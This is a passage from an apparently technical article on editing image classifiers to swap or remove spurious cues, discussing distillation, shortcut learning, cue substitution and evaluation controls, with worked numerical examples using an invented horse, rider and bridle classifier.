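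Another possible reason is that distillation replaces a definite answer with a spread of probabilities, which can reduce overconfidence. In 2019, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* showed that even a badly trained teacher could improve a student. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used a teacher that gave every class the same probability. Students trained on a mixture of the true labels and this teacher's outputs reached 65.7% accuracy on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Students of a real teacher reached at most 64.4%, and networks trained without a teacher reached 64.0%. These networks all started untrained, so the size of the effect may differ for a student that starts with trained weights.

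The same study found that when students did become more like their teacher, their agreement with its mistakes increased more than their agreement with its correct answers. In one TinyImageNet experiment, agreement with the mistakes rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement with the correct answers. This matters for a concept swap because the readable copy acts as the teacher, and it is often less accurate than the network being trained to follow it.

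Xiong and colleagues also ran a user study in which 30 paid volunteers looked at photographs from pairs of confused classes and rated the deleted concepts as cues for each class. The volunteers tended to see each concept as a cue for both the correct class and the wrong one, with nearly identical average ratings. This suggests that the method picks ambiguous features. But the study included no randomly chosen concepts for comparison, and it tested people's opinions of the concepts, not the edited network.

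The other evidence comes from explanations of individual predictions. The original NFResNet50 had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and one of the deleted phrases was "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". After the edit, the estimated importance of the region matching that phrase fell from 0.11 to 0.05. This is closer to a test of the rule, but the researchers drew their examples from photographs that the edit had corrected. They also tested how the original network responded when they masked the centres of seven misclassified sword lilies. The same test on the edited network would have shown whether the flower's centre still affected its predictions.

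### Replacing a phrase instead of deleting it

An appendix to the same study describes a version that replaces concepts. It lists the phrases marked as harmful for all the confused classes and picks those that occur most often. For each one, it searches a larger collection of phrases for a substitute with the highest value of

replacement score = similarity to the class's helpful phrases − similarity to the harmful phrase

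The similarities are cosines between vectors. On Flower-102, replacing various numbers of concepts improved the test accuracy of both NFResNet50 and its copy. The researchers compare the edited models with the unedited ones, but not with models whose concepts were deleted or replaced at random, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the new concepts.

This search would probably not choose the bridle to replace the rider. Suppose "bridle" has a similarity of 0.7 to helpful phrases such as "mane" and "hooves", and 0.8 to "rider", because both relate to riding. Its replacement score is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. If "long tail" has similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, it scores 0.4, so the search would choose it over "bridle". An editor who still wants the bridle would have to add it by hand and set its weight.

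### Why matching outputs may leave the old rule in place

Even if the swap in the copy is perfect, the network may not learn it. The table uses the invented horse scores again to compare the original network, which uses the rider, with an edited copy that uses the bridle.

| Photograph | Original network | Edited copy | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridden horse with bridle | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Loose horse, no bridle or rider | 2 | 2 | 0 |
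| Led horse with bridle, no rider | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Ridden camel, no bridle | 4 | 1 | −3 |

If the training photographs are all of the first two kinds, the original network already matches the edited copy exactly, so distillation has nothing to correct and the network keeps using the rider. Only photographs that show one cue without the other can teach it the new rule.

Experiments confirm that a student can match a teacher's outputs by using a different cue. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) trained small networks to tell five wading birds apart by imitating larger ones. They put a handwritten digit in the corner of every training photograph, using the same digit for every photograph of a given bird. In the test photographs, the digits were random. The three teachers didn't depend on the digits and were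 right at least 97% of the time. Their students were right 45.6%, 32.0% and 24.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When half of the photographs had digits, the students reached 83.9%, 62.7% and 72.7%, compared with 90% to 92% without digits.

Matching the teacher's internal features as well as its outputs helped. The best such method raised the three lowest figures to 86.4%, 66.9% and 58.3%. But matching features is difficult when the teacher is a concept graph or a table of weights, because its layers have no obvious counterparts in the network.

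Matching explanations avoids that problem. In an earlier study, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, computed a heatmap for each model showing which parts of a picture supported its answer. They added a term to the distillation loss:

extra loss = λ × (1 − cosine similarity between the teacher's and student's heatmaps)

They tested this with a teacher from their own earlier work, which they had trained to rely on the bird instead of the background. In the training photographs, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. On the opposite combinations, four kinds of student were right only 20% to 28% of the time after ordinary distillation, and 32% to 38% with the extra term. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the students' answers still followed the background. Heatmaps might work better for the horse swap because a rider and a bridle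 are in different parts of the picture, but neither of the two editing methods uses heatmaps.

The choice of photographs seems to matter more than the student's starting weights. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled teachers trained to resist spurious cues, using both text and images. They measured dependence on these cues by the drop in accuracy from ordinary test examples to ones where the cues mislead. With ordinary distillation, students and teachers differed by 12.7 points on this measure. Starting the students with the teacher's weights reduced the difference to 11.5, and better-balanced data reduced it to 8.2. In a concept swap, the student starts with the weights of a network that already uses the unwanted cue, so it doesn't get even the small benefit of good starting weights.

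This method requires photographs of led horses and of riders on other animals, as in ordinary retraining. The photographs may not need labels, but only if the edited copy detects riders and bridles correctly, because the copy then supplies the training targets.

*Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that extracts logical rules from a biased network, fine-tunes the network to remove the shortcut they reveal, and then extracts new rules to verify that the shortcut is gone. An editor could check a concept swap the same way, by building a second readable copy from the edited network and seeing whether the bridle has replaced the rider in it. Building this copy also requires photographs that show the two cues separately, because otherwise the copy could match the network's outputs using either cue.

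## What the edited classifier does when the original cue is absent

The swap was meant to help the classifier recognise horses without riders, so the edited classifier needs testing on photographs of riderless horses, both with and without bridles. It may also now mistake other animals in bridles for horses. A crossed test therefore covers every combination of horse, rider and bridle, each present or absent, and reports the result for each combination separately.

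### Eight kinds of photograph

The invented vectors can illustrate such a test. The horse weights were (2, 0, 1) before the swap and are (0, 2.5, 1) after it. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "horse" if its score is above 2.5, and a donkey's body produces 0.7 times the signal of a horse's body.

| Photograph | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ridden horse with bridle | 4.2, horse | 3.0, horse |
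| Led horse with bridle, no rider | 2.2, no label | 3.0, horse |
| Ridden horse, no bridle | 3.0, horse | 1.0, no label |
| Loose horse, no bridle or rider | 1.0, no label | 1.0, no label |
| Ridden donkey with bridle | 3.9, horse | 2.7, horse |
| Donkey with bridle, no rider | 1.9, no label | 2.7, horse |
| Cyclist | 2.0, no label | 0, no label |
| Empty field | 0, no label | 0, no label |

After the swap, the classifier recognizes the led horse but still misses the loose one. It no longer recognizes the horse ridden without a bridle, which had got 2 of its 3 points from its rider, and it now wrongly accepts the bridled donkey. The classifier was right about five of the eight kinds before the swap and four after it.

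That doesn't make the swap a failure, because the eight kinds are not equally common, and a single accuracy figure depends mostly on the mix of photographs. Suppose a riding school has 100 photographs of horses: 70 ridden with bridles, 25 led with bridles, one ridden without a bridle and four loose. The classifier would find 71 of the horses before the swap and 95 after it. In 100 photographs from a pasture, with 95 loose horses and five wearing bridles (three led and two ridden), it would find two before and five after.

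Each rare kind needs enough photographs, because with only 50, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. An editor with too few real examples might use an image generator to remove riders or bridles, but should check that the cue is gone. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used a generator to change the backgrounds of photographs and a second model to accept or reject the results. The generator rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted pictures had changed from one type of background to the other.

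### Putting more weight on the horse's body

An editor could try to rescue the loose horse by also raising the weight on the body. If that weight is β, a loose horse scores β, a bridled horse scores 2 + β and a bridled donkey scores 2 + 0.7β. With β at 3, all four kinds of horse score at least 3.0 and get the right label. But the bridled donkey now scores 4.1, more than a loose horse, so no threshold can accept every horse and reject the donkey. Separating them requires

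β > 2 + 0.7β, or β > 6.67

With β at 7, the loose horse scores 7.0 and the bridled donkey 6.9, which leaves a very narrow gap for the threshold.

Dropping the bridle works better. With the weights (0, 0, 3), every horse scores 3.0, both donkeys score 2.1 and the cyclist scores 0, so a threshold of 2.5 classifies all eight kinds correctly. In this example, removing the rider and strengthening the body would be enough.

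The example favours the body as a cue because every horse in it gives the same clear body signal. A horse half hidden by a fence might produce only 0.7, the same as a donkey. With the weights (0, 0, 3), it would score 2.1 and go unlabelled. With the swapped weights, it would score 2.7 if it wore a bridle. The bridle therefore helps most when horses are hard to see and donkeys are scarce.

The network must also have learned to represent the horse's body, because changing the final weights can't recover a signal that the features don't contain. Alavi retrained only the last layer of two networks so that they would stop using spurious cues. One network was pretrained on ImageNet, and its accuracy on the worst-classified group reached 95.7%. The other had learned only from small pictures of cats and dogs in which every spurious cue was more reliable than the animal. It reached 19.0%, compared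 with 71.3% when the whole network was retrained.

### When removing one cue makes another more harmful

The horse ridden without a bridle is an example of a wider problem, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car against a city or country scene, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The classifier has to tell city types of car from country types. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both were mismatched in only 0.25% of pictures.

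After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had 97.6% accuracy on pictures in the same mix as the training data (the "training mix"). Its accuracy was 69 percentage points lower on pictures where both cues were misleading. The researchers then tried methods that use labels for one of the cues to discourage the network from relying on it. The table shows how many percentage points each network's accuracy changed from its accuracy on the training mix.

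| Training method | Labelled cue | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Emphasis on the worst group | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Emphasis on the worst group | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
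| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Every method reduced the harm from the labelled cue and increased the harm from the other one. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one cue makes a classifier rely more on others.

Alavi shows that accuracy can fall in this way even if the network relies on the other cue exactly as much as before. In Alavi's simplified model, the object and each cue add to the score of the right class when they point to it and subtract from it when they mislead. Suppose a bird contributes 3 points, an invented figure, the background 4.4 and a watermark 2.6, the strengths Alavi measured for those two cues in one network. If the background misleads and the watermark helps, the total is

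3 − 4.4 + 2.6 = 1.2

and the classifier is right. Once it stops using the watermark, the total is 3 − 4.4 = −1.4, and it is wrong. The background still counts for 4.4, but the watermark no longer offsets it. The horse ridden without a bridle lost its label in the same way.

When both cues mislead, removing the watermark helps, raising the total from −4.0 to −1.4. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a cue never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since every method in the table reduced the drop for pictures where both cues misled.

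The model also predicted the results for real photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Training on randomly chosen backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Adding or removing watermarks at random lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. But accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both. The losses were much larger for the pictures of cats and dogs, to which Alavi had added eight artificial cues. Making four of those cues uninformative lowered accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

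An editor needs to know what caused any new errors, and this depends on how the classifier was changed. Changing the weight on "rider" by hand leaves every other weight the same, so any new errors come from losing the support that "rider" provided. Retraining can also make the network rely more on another cue. In the landbird classifier, for example, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that the substitute may be a cue nobody knows about. Cues may also compete during training. *MiMu* (2025) found that networks trained with both a background cue and a watermark cue did better than those trained with the background cue alone, apparently because they relied less on the background.

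To tell the two explanations apart, the editor can repaint only the saddle, for example, and measure how much this changes the horse score before and after the swap. If the change is larger after the swap, the network has come to rely more on the saddle. This test should use scores rather than labels, because altering one of the eight cues in the cat and dog pictures rarely changed the label. A test based on labels found none of the cues in three of five training runs, while one based on scores found all eight in every run.

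The substitution can be small in ordinary photographs. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and Li and colleagues found that adding a similar one to the validation pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. After they retrained the model's last layer on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, the watermark raised accuracy by 36 points. The six-point difference amounts to three of the 50 validation pictures of cartons.

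Li and colleagues' own remedy handled all the known cues together by training a separate last layer for each way of altering the pictures, and another classifier to weight the layers. On UrbanCars, the drops shrank to 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was and 5.9 when both were. Applying this approach to the horse rule would require listing everything that tends to accompany a rider, such as saddles, hurdles and riding arenas.

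### Cues that stay in use after removal

According to Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, a network may also keep using a cue after someone has removed it inside the network, while the cue is still in the photograph. This doesn't imply that a classifier detects riders in photographs that have none.

They start with two versions of a picture, one with the cue and one without. For UrbanCars, they delete the object beside the car or replace the scene behind it. For the bird pictures, they replace a land background with a water one, or the reverse. They run both versions through the same network. Then, at one layer of the first run, they replace the features at the cue's own location with the features from the second run, leave all other locations alone, and let the later layers finish. They repeat this separately for each layer, and measure how much of the cue's effect the replacement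 removes:

withdrawability = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

All three scores are for the class that the network originally predicted. Suppose a picture of a ridden horse scores 4.2, and the same picture with the rider painted out scores 2.2. If replacing the rider's features at an early layer gives 2.4, withdrawability is (4.2 − 2.4) / (4.2 − 2.2) = 0.9. If replacing them at a late layer gives 4.0, withdrawability is 0.1, and most of the rider's influence remains.

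Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on both collections. In 86% to 93% of the picture pairs, withdrawability fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three layers in a row. The drop typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In about 80% to 88% of pairs, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the cue's location before this drop. By the later layers, the network had copied information about the cue to other parts of the picture.

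These percentages cover only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the class score by at least 0.5. Replacing land with water also adds evidence for the other class, as well as removing a cue. Part of the decline in the transformer may come from its architecture. Image transformers usually compute the class scores from a separate summary, called the class token, which the replacement does not edit directly. If this one does, replacing the picture's features after the last layer cannot change the scores.

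This matters when an editor tries to suppress a rider who is in the photograph, but not when the horse is riderless, because then the network has no rider to detect. Blanking out the features at the rider's location will work in an early layer but probably not in a late one, where the features at the horse's location also contain information about the rider. Projecting the rider's direction out of the features at every location avoids this problem if the information copied to other locations still points in the same direction.

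Wang and Lu also trained a small network to choose a layer for each picture and fill in the features that would have been there without the cue. The network needs a mask of the cue for every new picture. On the bird pictures, accuracy on the worst group was 93.8% with this method, 91.4% when they always used the single best layer, and 75.8% with no correction. They measured the cue's remaining influence as the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction for the cue-free picture, divided by the distance before correction. It was 0.14 with this method and 0.27 with the single best layer.

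On the same measure, a network trained with emphasis on the worst group scored 0.64, even though its worst-group accuracy was 91.0%. A classifier can therefore get most of the difficult pictures right while the old cue still affects its scores. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because an uncorrected network should score 1 by this definition, but Wang and Lu report 0.89.

### Fine-tuning towards named concepts

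The horse example suggests shifting weight to the horse's own parts, and a recent method does something similar for many classes at once. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, had a language model propose concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation model marked the concepts in the training pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned classifiers so that their relevance maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the prediction, agreed with the marks:

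loss = 0.8 × (0.5 × missing relevance inside the marks + 1.2 × relevance outside them) + 0.2 × classification loss

The classification loss rewards the network for keeping its own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. The training set had only 1,500 pictures, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. The table gives the average change in accuracy for four networks, in percentage points, and shows the other 500 classes separately.

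| Test pictures | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied poses and settings) | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and sculptures) | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| Sketches | +2.38 | +0.83 |

On the two collections of difficult photographs, the gains were as large for classes left out of fine-tuning as for classes included in it. This suggests the networks learned something general, such as relying less on backgrounds.

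Two further comparisons on ImageNet-A support that reading. Marking the whole object instead of its named parts gave about four fifths of the improvement in both networks the researchers tried. In one of those networks, they also removed each term of the loss in turn. Without the term that rewards relevance inside the marks, accuracy was 24.10%, almost the same as the full method's 24.11%. Without the term that penalises relevance outside them, it fell to 19.14%, not far above the original 16.09%. Suppressing unwanted regions, the removal half of a swap, therefore gave nearly all of the benefit on these photographs. On ImageNet-R, however, removing the term for the wanted concepts lowered accuracy by two points.

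The tests don't show which cue a network stopped using for any particular class. The relevance maps matched object outlines better after fine-tuning, but the training had rewarded that match. Repainting the backgrounds and measuring the scores would have been a more independent check.

An editor could adapt the method to the horse rule by marking bridles and leaving riders unmarked. Elisha and colleagues allow useful surroundings as concepts, such as water for a duck, so the language model might well propose "rider" for a horse, and the editor would have to remove it. The segmentation model also tends to miss parts that cover less than 2% of a picture, as many bridles do. And because the classification loss reinforces existing predictions, a led horse that the network already misclassifies would keep its wrong label unless the editor supplied the right one. The method still helped on ImageNet-A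 when it used true labels instead of the network's predictions, but accuracy was about three points lower than with the predictions.

### Three kinds of generalisation

"The edit generalises" can mean that it works on new images of the edited class, on other classes that contain the concept, or on images without the old cue. An edit can succeed in one of these cases and fail in another.

Researchers have often tested edited classifiers on held-out images. For the horse rule, these are photographs of horses that the editor did not use to find the vectors or set the weights. Most of them will show both a rider and a bridle, so the classifier could do well by using either cue or both.

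The 2021 layer edits provide the best evidence that an edit can transfer between classes. An edit made with one class of vehicle also corrected errors in others, and *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* showed that the improvement extended to textures the edit had not used. The results of concept-guided fine-tuning on unseen classes are weaker evidence because they don't track any single concept from one class to another. Transfer is useful when remapping snow to road, but it is a problem if an editor wants to change only the horse score.

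The third is the purpose of the swap, but UrbanCars and the bird pictures do not test it directly. Their images contain a different version of the old cue, which points to the wrong class. Removing that cue raises the score of the right class relative to the wrong one, but a riderless horse has no misleading rider to remove. The large gains on those collections are therefore weak evidence of how many riderless horses a removal would recover. In the example, setting the first weight to zero removes the rider's effect. This leaves the loose horse at 1.0 and lowers the led horse from 2.2 to 1.0, because the bridle had counted only through that weight. Any gain has to come from a new cue, more weight on the existing ones or a lower threshold. The ten pruning scenarios from 2022 are closer to this case, because the test photographs lacked the animal from the training photographs, though they had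 a different animal in its place. In those scenarios, rescaling the remaining weights helped more than pruning alone.

These results all concern removing a cue. He et al. replaced concepts in their ship classifier, but measured accuracy only on ordinary test photographs. Nobody appears to have installed a chosen cue in an image classifier and then measured all three kinds of generalisation.

### What to compare the swap with

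Accuracy on led horses could rise for reasons other than the swap of rider for bridle. One control is a random swap of equal size, which moves weight from one arbitrary concept to another. Alavi ran a comparable control when retraining on altered bird pictures. Well-chosen alterations raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 98.2%, while random ones with the same budget raised it to 76.3%. Almost a third of the gain was therefore possible without knowing the right cues.

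A control edit of "equal size" should match the swap's effect on the scores. The horse swap changes the weights by (−2, 2.5, 0), a change of length 3.2. In a layer with thousands of features, a change of that length in a random direction would barely affect the scores of real photographs, so almost any deliberate edit would look good by comparison. A fairer control picks two other concepts, changes their effects on the horse score by −2 and +0.8 points, as the swap does for the rider and the bridle, and repeats this with many pairs.

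The second control is fine-tuning on the same data, which must include everything the editor used. The four groups of horse photographs used to compute the rider and bridle vectors would also teach an ordinary network not to depend on riders. If fine-tuning uses only one exemplar while the edit uses several hundred photographs, the comparison favours the edit.

The third control is accuracy on unrelated classes such as sofas. The classes most at risk, such as donkeys, camels and bicycles, need a separate figure because an overall average can hide a large drop in a few classes. On ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, even the 0.25% limit from the 2021 tests allows 125 additional errors, enough to misclassify every image in two 50-image classes.

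Counterfactual tests also need a baseline that uses the same type of alteration as the test. Alavi first compared each alteration with harmless ones such as flipping or cropping the picture. Against that baseline, 10 of 30 dummy alterations, such as exchanging one water background for another, wrongly appeared to change a cue the network used. The false alarms disappeared when Alavi instead built the baseline from dummy alterations of the same type. For the rider, a suitable baseline would be replacing the rider with a different one.

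The simplest alternative to the swap is to change the threshold and leave the weights alone. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* suggests that fine-tuning may have corrected some "iPod" errors in a similar way, by making a class more or less likely whatever the picture shows. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.1 lets the original classifier recognise the led horse, which scores 2.2, while still rejecting the cyclist, which scores 2.0. It then gets six of the eight kinds right without any edit. The swapped classifier also gets six right if its threshold rises to 2.8, which excludes the donkeys. At these thresholds, the original accepts the ridden donkey and misses the loose horse, while the swapped version misses both kinds of horse without a bridle.
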